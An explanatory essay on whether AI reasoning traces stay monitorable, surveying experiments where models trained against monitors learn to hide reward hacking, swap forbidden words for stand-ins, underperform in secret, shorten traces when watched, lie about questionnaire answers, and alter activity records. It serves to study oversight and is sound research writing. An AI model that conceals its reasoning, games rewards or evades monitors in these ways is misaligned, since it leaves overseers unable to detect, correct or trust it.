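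A developer can also use a monitor to discard flagged attempts without training on its verdict. Suppose an agent cheats in 40 runs out of 100, and the monitor flags 38 of the cheats and none of the honest runs. Discarding the flagged runs leaves 60 honest runs and the two cheats the monitor missed, which are about 3% of the accepted runs. RL that penalises flagged runs also favours the 62 unflagged ones, but it does so repeatedly, changing the agent each time. If unflagged cheats are easier to produce than honest solutions, their share can grow far beyond 3%.

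Baker and colleagues compared the two uses. They let each agent attempt a task up to 32 times and accepted the first attempt that the monitor passed. Early in training, the agent trained against the monitor produced more honest solutions and no more cheating than the agent trained only on test results. About a quarter of the way through training, cheating began to rise quickly among its accepted solutions, but stayed low among those of the other agent. However, midway through training, the agent trained only on test results often used up all 32 attempts without producing one that the monitor would accept.

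This comparison supports the view more strongly than the fall in detection alone. The tasks and the monitor were the same, so the difference came from using the monitor's verdicts to train the agent. The comparison also shows that a mild penalty can help for a while. A developer who knew when the hiding began could stop training just before it and keep the benefit. The researchers could tell when it began only because they had built tasks on which they could count the cheating independently. In ordinary training, fewer flags from the monitor could mean either less cheating or better hiding.

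For this reason OpenAI recommends that developers "refrain from applying strong supervision directly" to the traces of their most advanced models, and that they use even light supervision with extreme caution. If a company wants to show users a tidy version of the reasoning, a separate model can write a summary, so the trace itself needs no supervision. Baker and colleagues accept that leaving traces unsupervised may mean using a slightly weaker or more expensive model. They call this a "monitorability tax".

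Mowshowitz and Schulz both argue that even repairing the faulty tasks a monitor has found puts some pressure on traces. OpenAI used its monitor this way during the first experiment, when it repaired the tasks that the two shortcuts had exploited. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such repairs could put pressure on traces, but they had found no evidence of it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes a position between the two. Its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview says the company does not train directly against its monitors but does act on what they find. When early users found the model taking destructive shortcuts, Anthropic added training tasks that penalised such behaviour. These tasks gave no reward for completion, so the model would gain no more from hiding a shortcut than from not taking one. That removes much of the incentive that Baker and colleagues' agent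 had, at least within those tasks.

### Substitutes for forbidden strings

Baker and colleagues' agent could cheat without writing about it. Joey Skaf and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on steganographic chain-of-thought, tested what happens when a model needs the words a developer penalises. They chose tasks on which small models do much better with a written trace. The reward was a score for the right answer minus a penalty for each use of certain strings. The strings were harmless in themselves, and the models had no opportunity to cheat.

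One task was multiplication. When the researchers penalised the usual symbol for it, the model switched to an ordinary synonym. When they penalised that synonym and several others, it switched to another standard notation. They then drew up a list of about 70 terms, and it used a near-identical symbol that was not on the list. Anyone who read the trace would still have seen a multiplication. Instagram members got past a list of hashtags in much the same way, by changing a letter.

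In another task, the model had to track which side of a coin faced up after a series of flips, and the researchers penalised the words for the two sides. In the run that succeeded, the model replaced them with stand-ins unrelated to the original words. To check whether the model was using these stand-ins, the researchers forced its trace to begin with a fixed one, regardless of the coin's true state. Accuracy over 320 problems fell from 98% to about 55%, close to the 50% that guessing would give. When they forced the same opening without a stand-in, accuracy stayed at 98%. The model was evidently using the stand-ins to reach its answers.

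This is the clearest case of encoding in these experiments, but the model did not find the code easily. It found a full solution within six hours in only one of the three final training runs. Models learned faster when the researchers suggested a code or added ready-made examples to the training data. The researchers also penalised very short traces. Without that penalty, the model might have written almost nothing and lost some accuracy.

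The third task tested whether the habit would spread to names that had never appeared in training. A model read stories and answered questions about what the characters knew or believed, and the researchers penalised it for writing certain characters' names. When they gave it stories with new names, it avoided many of those too, using substitutes such as nicknames and initials. The substitutes appeared in both sets of stories almost as soon as the penalties began. Performance on the task dipped at first and then recovered.

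So the model had learned to avoid names in general, and had not just memorised a replacement for each one. How much reasoning the new names carried is less certain, because the test with forced stand-ins covered only the coin task. Some traces contained nonsense syllables or had no recognisable scheme. In an early version, the instructions happened to ask for answers in lower case. The model began to write names in lower case too, and training reinforced this because it was enough to avoid the penalty.

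Skaf and colleagues call these traces "steganographic", meaning that the monitor cannot detect the reasoning and the model uses the text to solve the task. Their monitor was a list of strings, so a model could escape detection by changing a spelling. Schulz and colleagues object that the reasoning stayed legible and was not hidden inside innocent-looking text. In their own experiments, models learned to reason in an undisguised code far more readily than to conceal their reasoning in text about something else, though one unusually convenient cover task made concealment easy. The forbidden-string experiments therefore show models evading a word filter. A second AI model reading the full trace would probably have understood most of the substitutes from context.

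### Hiding on tasks outside the training

A penalty would do more damage if a model that learned to hide one kind of cheating also hid others. In 2026 another group of researchers tested this on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions, each with its own way to cheat:

- a leaked but incorrect score sheet pointed to the wrong answer;
- the user stated a belief, and agreeing with it earned the reward;
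- a faulty piece of code passed a narrow set of leaked tests;
- a morally corrupt choice benefited the user.

The instructions told the model to ignore the leaked material, but the reward went to the answer this material favoured. A second AI model took away reward if the trace revealed the cheating. The researchers trained the model on three of the sets plus 800 ordinary questions, then tested it on the fourth. They repeated this with each set left out in turn, using four random seeds. They also tested the models on a fifth set, in which a user stated a dangerous medical belief and agreeing with it could have caused harm.

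On the kinds of question used in training, the models cheated almost whenever they could, and the monitor flagged almost none of their traces. They also cheated on the set left out of training and on the medical questions, and detection stayed near zero. Penalising only the models' final summaries produced the same pattern. In some traces, the model pretended to be unsure about an easy question and then appeared to guess. In others, it wrote about side issues, or reasoned normally and reached the rewarded answer without mentioning the leak.

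In these traces, the model left out its use of the leaked material and sometimes added a false account. It didn't need a code, because choosing the answer that a leaked score sheet favours doesn't take a long calculation. The tasks between which the hiding transferred were also similar, since all the questions were multiple-choice and placed the leaked material in a labelled block. When the researchers put the leak in ordinary prose instead, the larger model's hiding carried over in only two of the four arrangements. The published graphs show the clearest of the four runs, so they establish that hiding can spread to new tasks but give little idea of how often it would.

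### Strong penalties and weak ones

A fair objection to both experiments with cheating is that they began by rewarding models for cheating. A model trained on tasks without loopholes would have had nothing to hide. But developers do not know where the loopholes are. OpenAI's most advanced model found two that staff had not planned, and they affected nearly all its training tasks. Developers are also most tempted to penalise traces just after they discover cheating, when training is already rewarding it.

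The objection about evidence is harder to answer. Baker and colleagues' monitor read only the trace, and the string filters matched text without interpreting its meaning. A better monitor would be harder to fool, although repeated feedback can help a model find the monitor's weaknesses. Anthropic tested this by asking Mythos Preview to rewrite records of cheating that Anthropic's training monitor had reliably caught. With one attempt per record, the model reduced detection but never got a record below the level that Anthropic treats as severe. With up to ten attempts, and access to the monitor's reasoning between them, it got about 40% of the records below that level. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard on the monitor, because Anthropic does not train models against it. A developer that did would give the model far more than ten rounds of feedback, though usually only as a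 score.

The penalties in the experiments were also strong. In Baker and colleagues' version, a single flag removed the agent's whole reward. Companies have since applied much weaker pressure by accident. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to traces in about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes. The error affected office tasks, graphical interface use and some science and engineering problems. It also affected two earlier models. Anthropic does not know whether the error changed how the model reasons.

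OpenAI made a similar mistake and investigated the effects. In the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, an AI grader that could see traces scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI found no measurable effect on the grader's scores, and the model's monitorability stayed about the same. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI models safely even if they cannot be trusted, assessed the investigation in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Its reviewer concluded that these findings removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake had raised.

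The remaining 20% comes from the size of modern training. OpenAI's comparison could not rule out that the trace swayed the grader in 1% of cases. The reviewer guesses that the whole training run might have involved ten trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so 1% of 1.5% of it would be 1.5 billion tokens. That could be more RL than almost any published experiment on the subject has used. OpenAI ran its own experiments, and the trace features it measured did not change substantially, even though nearly all the experiments put pressure on more samples than the training of any of its released models had. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those features. A rare feature, such as an occasional mention of a harmful goal, might disappear sooner without affecting the general score. The reviewer puts the chance that something like this happened at about 3%.

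These accidents are evidence against the claim that any contact between traces and rewards quickly ruins monitoring. They are weaker evidence about deliberate penalties, because a grader that happens to see a trace may ignore it, whereas a monitor inside the reward responds mainly to the trace. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that pressure on traces mostly changes how willing a model is to mention things that it doesn't need to write down. The pressure probably does much less to improve the model's ability to do complicated reasoning out of sight. If so, the main danger is that models will leave misbehaviour out of their traces, especially misbehaviour that takes little reasoning.

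Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, agrees that developers should probably avoid training on traces but worries that people treat this as a complete solution. Avoiding penalties removes one cause of hiding, but a sufficiently capable and deceptive model could still decide to keep its plans out of the trace.

Further training may also partly reverse the hiding that a penalty teaches. Bakker and Anwar started with a small model that had been trained, using other researchers' methods, to pass visible tests while evading a trace monitor. The monitor caught 1.4% of its cheating. After one form of further training, meant to make the traces more informative, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating that remained, but it also flagged 20.1% of the runs that contained no cheating. A more constrained version raised the share of genuine solutions from 11.2% to 48.6%. Both versions substantially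 reduced the cheating itself, so pressure on a trace can improve a model's conduct when it rewards disclosure.

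## The view that hard reasoning has to stay readable

Baker and colleagues' agent could drop its plan from the trace because emptying a test takes almost no planning. A model that has to work something out at length has less freedom to leave its reasoning out. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a trace may reveal misbehaviour: models have a propensity to think out loud even on tasks they could do silently, and they need to think out loud to finish hard tasks. The view that hard reasoning stays readable depends on the second reason. The penalties in the cheating experiments may have removed little more than the propensity.

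### Why a long calculation goes through the trace

Nearly all leading models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of text into a long list of numbers and passes the list up through a fixed stack of layers, each of which does a limited amount of work. The model picks its next token from the top layer's output. While processing one token, a layer can also use the model's results for earlier tokens, but only results from lower in the stack. Intermediate results therefore move forward through the text and up through the layers. They can get back to the bottom only through the chosen token, which becomes part of the text and enters the bottom layer on the next pass.

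Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each layer can do one step of a calculation in which every step needs the result of the step before. If the model has to answer immediately, it can do 100 such steps, however long the question is. If it writes 1,000 tokens first, it can do up to about 100,000, but only by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. Only the written tokens pass from the last layer back to the first, so any calculation longer than 100 steps has to go through the text at least once.

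Real layers can do more than one simple step, which changes these figures, but the argument still holds because the work per token is limited. Korbak and colleagues describe the trace as working memory and cite a theoretical result that a transformer with a trace is strictly more powerful than one without. Reasoning that the model must write down to reach the answer is called load-bearing.

Many tasks that look long to a person don't need a trace. Schulz and colleagues compare two puzzles. In one, the model adds up a list of numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by a small number such as 3. A person would keep a running total, but a transformer can work on many parts of the list at the same time without writing totals down. The other is a shell game, in which a ball starts under one of five cups and a series of moves rearranges them. If a standard conjecture about computational complexity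 is true, a transformer can follow the ball internally for only a limited number of moves, and in longer games it has to write down where the ball is.

In the coin-flip task from the experiments with forbidden words, the model did use its written stand-ins. But as with the sums, a transformer could in principle have tracked the coin without them.

How hard a task must be before a model needs its reasoning trace depends on the model, so there is no general threshold. The threshold has been rising because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

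### Written but not necessarily readable

By this argument, the model has to write something it can use on a later pass, but it doesn't have to write in English. Any symbols would work if the model used them consistently. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could give its tokens entirely different meanings that nobody else could decode. They expect readable text for a different reason, which is that models pick up habits from human writing before RL begins.

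Korbak and colleagues use the term "externalized reasoning property" for the combined claim that a transformer must use its trace as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can by default understand that trace. The first part follows from how transformers work, but the second is an observation about current models that further training could make false. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models drifted away from legible English under RL that scored only outcomes.

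A trace can also be readable and still leave out what an overseer needs to know. A model may need to write down its calculations but not their purpose. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong about OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, gives the example of a person plotting a revolution who knows that the secret police will read their notebook, but who can still use it for the train schedule and the price of eggs without mentioning the plot.

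The coding agent could do something similar. Suppose it could not edit the stored answers and decided to write a function that reproduced those forty answers without rounding prices correctly. It might need pages of working to find a pattern in the numbers, and most of that working would look like debugging. A monitor would see all the reasoning the cheat required and might still miss the cheat. A model's need to write out its reasoning therefore helps an overseer to the extent that the necessary steps reveal their purpose. A plan to copy files past a security system probably would reveal its purpose, but the working behind a formula might not.

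The view also assumes that the worst behaviour requires hard reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for many of the most severe risks, such as a model secretly copying itself out of its developer's computers, because these require planning ahead and avoiding detection. But they call it an open question, and they expect more exceptions as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks. For example, an agent with permission to delete a company's records could do so without hard reasoning.

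### Tasks that need the trace

Scott Emmons and other researchers also studied this question in 2025, separately from their work on measuring legibility and coverage. Schulz and colleagues cite the study as finding that unfaithful traces are less of a concern when a task takes many tokens of reasoning, because the model then has to use the trace to do the computation.

If hard reasoning has to stay readable, overseers can learn from what is missing in a trace. Suppose a kind of sabotage would take a model several pages of planning, and a monitor that reads the whole trace finds no such planning. The overseer can then argue that the model is not attempting that sabotage. Schulz and colleagues point out that this argument fails if the model can hide the planning inside text that seems to be about something else. In their experiments, learning to do this was hard for models but not impossible.

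Nobody has yet seen a production model use coded reasoning, and the difficulty of learning it is only one possible explanation. Schulz and colleagues mention two others: developers put little direct pressure on traces, so models are rarely rewarded for hiding their reasoning, and models may have too little control over what they write in them. The evidence on control has changed a good deal during 2026.

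### Poor control in March 2026

To evade a monitor on a hard task, a model has to solve the problem while controlling how its reasoning looks. The ideal test would check whether models that pursue harmful goals of their own accord can disguise their traces. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a more practical test of chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability, in which researchers gave models ordinary problems along with an instruction about the trace.

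The researchers made more than 13,000 tasks from problems in five existing benchmarks, including difficult science questions and software repairs. Each task came with one instruction for the model's reasoning, such as to write entirely in lower case, avoid certain words relevant to the problem, or add a given word to every sentence. A model's score was the share of its traces that followed their instructions.

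The researchers tested 13 reasoning models, which scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The models seemed to understand the task. Many wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. They were also far better at following instructions about their final answers, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

Larger models did somewhat better in the two families of open models that the researchers compared, though the gain tapered off at the largest sizes. Models that thought for longer did worse, perhaps partly because longer traces give more chances to slip. If a model follows an instruction in 99% of its sentences and a single slip counts as failure, it will succeed on about 37% of 100-sentence traces and fewer than 1% of 500-sentence traces.

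How much a slip helps an overseer depends on what it reveals. A stray capital letter in a lower-case trace reveals nothing useful. But if a model is trying not to mention altered test answers, a single mention in 500 sentences is enough for a careful monitor to find out about them. Long reasoning therefore offers some protection even against a model with fairly good control over what it writes, because it gives the model more chances to slip.

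Further training also seemed to reduce control. The score of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, fell by more than a factor of ten during RL on mathematics.

Telling models that someone was monitoring their traces raised their scores by at most about four percentage points. An automated search for prompts that would improve control found some that worked on the instructions used in the search, but the gains mostly disappeared on new kinds of instruction, such as writing without spaces between words.

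OpenAI concluded that models' poor control over their reasoning traces made monitoring more trustworthy, and that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to it at the time. It said it did not know why control was so poor or whether that would last. The test covers only a few kinds of control, and some have little to do with hiding. Reasoning in lower case conceals nothing, and avoiding particular words would help a model mainly against a word filter.

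Within weeks, METR (2026) found evidence that a developer could increase a model's control over the form of its reasoning without much effort. It fine-tuned four reasoning models on 240 examples of reasoning that followed instructions about its form. Average controllability on OpenAI's tasks, which differed from the training tasks, rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. The largest gains were on instructions to use a particular letter case, avoid certain words or add given sentences.

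The models still failed more than nine times out of ten. But 240 examples is very little data for a company that trains a leading model, and the company might include that many without meaning to teach control of the trace. METR similarly concluded that accidental pressure in training might be enough to raise the low scores.

### Much better control by September

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported in its account of the model's safety tests, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that Astra could control its reasoning trace better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to write down incriminating information.

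*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the card's results for traces of between 750 and 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking successfully controlled 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Because these traces are similar in length, Astra did not get its score just by writing less. If anything, the comparison understates Astra's advantage, because it can often do the same work in a shorter trace, and shorter traces are easier to control.

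Poor control may never have been as widespread as the March results suggested. Cheng (2026) writes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control than any model current in October, but nobody noticed when it came out because OpenAI's test did not yet exist. This is a forum comment, so it deserves less weight than a full study. The LessWrong essay similarly reports that Anthropic's Claude models had much more control than OpenAI's until Astra caught up, and suggests that Anthropic's accidental training on traces might be the reason. But newer Claude models do not always have more control. With the standard prompt, Mythos Preview had more than the later Mythos 5.1.

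Astra's score is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's March finding that control fell during RL, because Astra also went through RL and its control increased during training. OpenAI's November study likewise found that RL can increase control, as can training on text written by other models.

These results need not contradict each other. The March result came from one small model that practised only mathematics. In such training, a model is rewarded for correct answers, not for obeying requests about how its reasoning should look, so it could easily lose the ability to obey them. Developers train their leading models on a much wider range of tasks, some of which reward following detailed instructions. A model might apply that skill to its trace, much as METR's models applied what they had learned to new instructions. Text from other models could have a similar effect if it contained reasoning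 that followed such requests.

This explanation fits the evidence, but model size is another possible cause, because larger models also had more control in March. To separate the two, researchers would have to train models of the same size on different mixtures of tasks and compare their control. Until then, the March result is a poor basis for expecting more RL to protect monitoring. OpenAI says it is trying to understand the increase and whether it can be reversed in future training.

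UK AISI researchers tested whether models could leave specified content out of their reasoning when told to. This kind of control matters more for monitoring than control over letter case. Recent models did better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up when the trace ran to tens of thousands of words, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site iFeng.

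These results support a weaker version of the view. Long reasoning still tends to expose a model, but the trace may now have to be very long. Earlier models could be relied on to fail at almost any instruction about their traces, but Astra can be expected to follow one more often than not when its trace is about a thousand tokens long.

### Evasion with and without an instruction to hide

A model that leaves something out when instructed to has shown that it can, but it might not do so unprompted. UK AISI limits its finding to models under explicit instructions, and has no figures on how often models omit things this way in ordinary use.

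Most of the evidence on Astra is also about ability. When OpenAI told it to underperform on a skills test and hide it, Astra escaped even monitors designed to look for this behaviour. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model if the model tried to underperform in secret. Astra also got some acts of sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. In one experiment, it had a secret side task and guidance on how to do it. It reliably kept its intentions out of the trace up to about 10,000 tokens, after which its success fell quickly. Monitors that watched the model's actions were usually much harder to evade.

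OpenAI gave Astra mathematical side tasks to solve without alerting a monitor. Astra solved them, but a monitor that read both its trace and its actions, looking for irrelevant mathematics, detected the side task every time. Tomek Korbak, who had by then moved to OpenAI, wrote that the company had found no case of Astra evading monitoring on tasks it could not do without a trace.

This is the best recent evidence for the view, because it comes from a model with far more control than those in the March study. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that take little reasoning. However, the monitor's task was easy in one respect, because it was looking specifically for mathematics that had no place in the main task. An overseer usually has to spot harmful reasoning without knowing its subject, and that reasoning may look like an ordinary part of the work.

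OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. Mowshowitz's review of its system card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that in some tests the new model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

In some cases Astra tried to evade monitoring just because it knew about it, without being instructed to. GPT-5.6 Sol had not done this. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports that in one test "simply informing the model that a CoT monitor is present" could make Astra shorten its trace disproportionately. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, this happened when the model was attempting something bad, and it occasionally got past monitors that saw only the trace.

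The essay treats this as strong evidence that the model knows when it is misbehaving. A simpler explanation is that Astra may have learned in training to say less about certain subjects when someone was watching, which would produce the same short traces even if it didn't judge its behavior to be wrong. Either way, an overseer has less to read in the cases that matter most.

Astra seems better at making itself harder to monitor than at making itself easier to monitor. A monitor reading its trace caught less of its cheating when OpenAI asked it to be harder to monitor than when OpenAI asked it to be easier to monitor. But the request to be easier to monitor did not make the model more monitorable than it was by default. An overseer therefore cannot yet make up for a loss of monitorability just by telling the model to reveal its reasoning.

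The evidence is more mixed on what models do when nobody mentions hiding or monitors. Astra's traces revealed less than Sol's even in tests without pressure to evade, partly because Astra writes less. But iFeng reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to alter records of their own activity and to weaken the monitoring of work inside the company, and that their reasoning stayed transparent as they did. METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself.

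OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. That is encouraging if the monitor was equally good at catching misbehaviour in both models. But Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information, so if the monitor relied on traces, it could have flagged Astra less partly because it missed more of Astra's misbehaviour.

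## The view that traces grow opaque whether or not anyone monitors them

OpenAI's staff do not blame monitoring for the loss of information in Astra's traces. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a statement in which Korbak attributes the loss to "a jump in intelligence". He believes that neither direct pressure on the traces nor changes to the model's architecture caused it. If he is right, a developer could train a model without monitors and still end up with traces that overseers cannot use.

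Traces could grow opaque in two ways even if no one monitors them. The wording could drift from ordinary English because nothing in training prevents this, or the model could stop writing down its reasoning because it no longer needs to.

### Odd words in OpenAI's traces

When RL scores only the final answer, two traces that reach the same answer earn the same reward, whatever their wording. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds four times, earning 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The average reward is 0.5, so training makes the wording of each success more likely, with a weight of +0.5, and the wording of each failure less likely, with a weight of −0.5. If a stray word such as "vantage" occurs in two of the successes and one of the failures, its net weight is +0.5, so training favors the word even though it did nothing to help.

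On the next problem, chance may make the word less frequent again. But nothing pulls it back towards its normal frequency in English, so over many thousands of updates it can drift far from that level. Developers can limit this drift by penalizing departures from the starting model's habits, but a strong penalty also stops the model from learning new ways to solve problems. Chance alone would move word frequencies in both directions, so a word that becomes steadily more common is probably slightly useful to the model, or tends to occur alongside a habit that is.

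Bronson Schoen, a researcher at the AI-safety organisation Apollo Research, has seen words become more frequent like this. Apollo works with OpenAI and can read raw traces that ordinary users never see. The 2026 Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *RL's a Hell of a Drug* repeats a colleague's guess that Schoen has read more of them than anyone else. Schoen describes the job as broad, exploratory reading to learn how models think about what they are doing, rather than a search for misbehaviour.

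An account of the interview on iFeng lists five words that became much more common during training and ended up far more frequent than in normal English: "craft", "vantage", "illusions", "disclaim" and "marinade". Schoen estimates that they have roughly their English meaning about a third of the time and are too vague to pin down the rest of the time. In one trace, the phrase "disclaimer illusions" appears in the middle of a mathematics problem, and the working then continues as before.

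"Craft" is the easiest to interpret. Models write it when they move from working on a problem to composing the reply, as in "let's craft message to final". Training would often reinforce a word that regularly comes just before a good answer, and "craft" may also help by marking when to stop working. "Illusions" sometimes seems to refer to creating a false impression, but in other cases Schoen can't identify what it refers to.

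When someone asks in the chat why the model keeps writing "illusions", it answers that it never used the word. The iFeng account takes this to mean that the model treats its reasoning and its replies as separate channels. Another possibility is that the chat system deleted the earlier traces, as such systems often do, so the model has no record of the word.

Schoen attributes the vocabulary to the fact that nothing requires a trace to be in standard English. Models have more room to write than they need, and they fill it with shorthand, much as people do in notes on their phones. This explains why odd words can spread, but not why these five did. It also leaves open whether the unclear uses are filler or have a meaning that readers have not worked out. The test from the coin-flip experiment could help, with researchers forcing a different word into the trace and checking whether the model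 still gets the answer right.

The estimate of one third is a single reader's judgement. Even so, there is good reason to doubt that the vocabulary is evasion, because the traces that Schoen describes also incriminate the models in plain language. In one test, researchers gave a model a questionnaire asking which extra powers it would like, such as more computing resources or wider network access. They then told it to resubmit its answers to a safety committee, which would refuse everything if the model asked for too much. The model wrote that this was obviously a test of deception, then argued over several pages for a tamer set of answers. When the researchers asked whether the two sets matched, it falsely said that they did. If the model had been hiding its reasoning from readers, it would have had more reason to disguise this lie than the mathematics.

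Other developers' models also have unprompted habits. According to the same account, about 8% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Fable made during RL contained swearing, which would be unlikely if the model were trying to please a censor. Strange wording can spread for reasons unrelated to moderation, as some of the extreme spellings on Instagram did.

### Rewards for brevity

To save money, a developer might give a correct answer 1 point and deduct 0.001 for each token in the trace. A correct answer with a 400-token trace in full sentences then scores 0.6, and one with a 60-token trace in shorthand scores 0.94. If the shorthand leads to the same answers, training will strongly favour it.

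The model can most easily drop words it does not need for the next step. The coding agent needs to track which tests still fail, but it does not need to write down why it is opening the file of stored answers. An overseer needs that reason far more than the list of failing tests. A length penalty can therefore remove evidence of misbehaviour even though it applies equally to every subject, and it would also remove explanations from honest traces.

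Compression alone had made one of Bakker and Anwar's three damaged models less monitorable. They repaired all three with a reward based on mutual information, which measures how much a reader's uncertainty about the output falls once they have seen the trace. In symbols,

I(T; O) = H(O) − H(O | T),

where T is the trace, O is the output, H(O) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the trace, and H(O | T) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose the coding agent is equally likely to repair the function or to edit the answers. The uncertainty is then one bit, the amount in a fair coin toss. A trace that always makes clear which it will do removes the whole bit. A trace that reads "two left, finishing now" in both cases removes none of it.

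Calculating this reward requires no monitor and no labelled examples of cheating. It made all three models more monitorable, so its success does not show what had made them harder to monitor. It also helped monitors better predict unsafe responses from models whose traces nobody had deliberately degraded. Ordinary training had evidently left those traces less informative than they could have been, even without penalising what they revealed.

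### Reasoning that leaves the page

Readers can at least try to decipher shorthand, but a model with enough no-CoT capability, meaning the ability to solve hard problems without writing any reasoning, may leave them nothing to read.

UK AISI measures this ability by giving models mathematics problems and allowing no written working. It rates each problem by how long a strong competition mathematics student would need to solve it. iFeng reports from the institute's December 2026 findings that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model the institute tested reached about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, and the model itself answers far faster.

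The size of the jump is a reason for some caution. In September, after limited testing, UK AISI had put Astra at about 30 minutes. It warned that contamination might have inflated the estimate, since Astra might have seen the problems or similar ones in training. *Astra is hard to monitor* estimates that Astra's general ability would have put it at 5 to 9 minutes. Outsiders cannot easily check, because OpenAI does not offer the public a version of Astra with its written reasoning turned off. The higher December figure does not rule out contamination.

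If the estimate is even roughly right, models can now do many more tasks without writing out reasoning that overseers could read. The coding agent never needed to write much to plan its edit of forty stored answers. Finding a formula that reproduces those answers but doesn't round prices correctly might take a good programmer half an hour, and a model like Astra could perhaps do some of that work without writing it down. Mathematics problems are an imperfect guide, though, because they include all the information needed to solve them. An agent planning sabotage has to learn about its surroundings and react to what it finds, which spreads the work over many separate actions.

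Part of the increase comes from a stage of training that has nothing to do with monitors. OpenAI's November study found that base models with lower perplexity can do more reasoning without a trace. A base model is one that has learned to predict text but has not yet gone through RL. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where N is the number of tokens in a test text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. One that gave each of them one in five would have a perplexity of 5.

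A plausible reason for the connection is that human writing often leaves out intermediate steps. If a text contains only "17 × 23 = 391", a model has to do the multiplication internally to predict "391" with confidence. The same holds for a detective story that names the murderer or a manual that gives the cause of a fault. Developers lower perplexity because it makes models better at almost everything, and this also improves their silent reasoning.

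draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without a trace, and calls on all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. A correlation of this kind does not show that better prediction is itself the cause, since larger models with more layers and better data also tend to have lower perplexity. For the question of monitoring, it hardly matters which of these is responsible. None of them involves penalising a trace.

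Ordinary RL may also make some reasoning unnecessary. The iFeng account of Schoen's interview describes joint research by Apollo and OpenAI on models that increasingly tried to satisfy whatever was scoring them. The researchers told a model that the scorer preferred one action and OpenAI preferred another, then swapped the two preferences, and the model's behaviour followed the scorer. Early in training, the traces contained long discussions of the scorer's preferences. Late in training, those discussions disappeared, although the behaviour followed the scorer's preferences more closely than before.

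According to the account, the model may have learned not to mention the subject. Alternatively, it may no longer have needed to think about it, as an experienced driver changes gear without deliberating. The trace would omit the subject either way, so the trace alone cannot show which explanation is right.

### Reports about Astra's architecture

A change in a model's design can also reduce how much of a calculation it has to write out. In the earlier example, a model with 100 layers could do 100 steps of a calculation before it had to write anything. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs some of its layers more than once before choosing a token. If it ran 40 of its 100 layers twice, it could do 140 steps, and only longer calculations would need intermediate steps in the text.

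At the start of September 2026, the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its Astra model. According to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), the report's source was an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. Researchers use "neuralese" to mean reasoning that a model does internally, in a form people cannot reliably read. Recurrent depth is commercially attractive because it gets more performance out of a smaller and cheaper model.

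Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny the report. He replied that the depth of Astra's computation, meaning how much it can do before it has to write something, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4 dates from 2023 and could do little in one step, so on that measure Astra must still write out much of its reasoning. But the comparison does not show how much deeper Astra's computation is than that of Sol, its immediate predecessor, which we would need to know to explain the sudden change between them.

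Pachocki also expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that do not depend on architecture, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra's own traces than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, which might eventually lead to models whose reasoning never appears as text.

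*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts, who were split on whether AI designs that reason internally will become dominant. It identified more than twenty ways in which oversight of AI could deteriorate. The summary of the work focuses on larger training runs, more capable models, greater autonomy and new designs, all of which developers pursue for reasons other than weakening oversight. In December, UK AISI's researchers saw no sign that the decline would reverse by itself.

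### Where Astra's traces lost the most

*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains a large part of Astra's decline in monitorability but argues that it cannot explain all of it. The decline was well out of line with earlier trends, and apparently nobody had predicted it. It was also uneven, appearing mainly in tests of destructive actions, in tests that involved secretly carrying out a harmful side task, and in questions about health, where some kinds of reasoning could raise legal or ethical objections. On some other tests, monitorability stayed almost perfect or close to Sol's.

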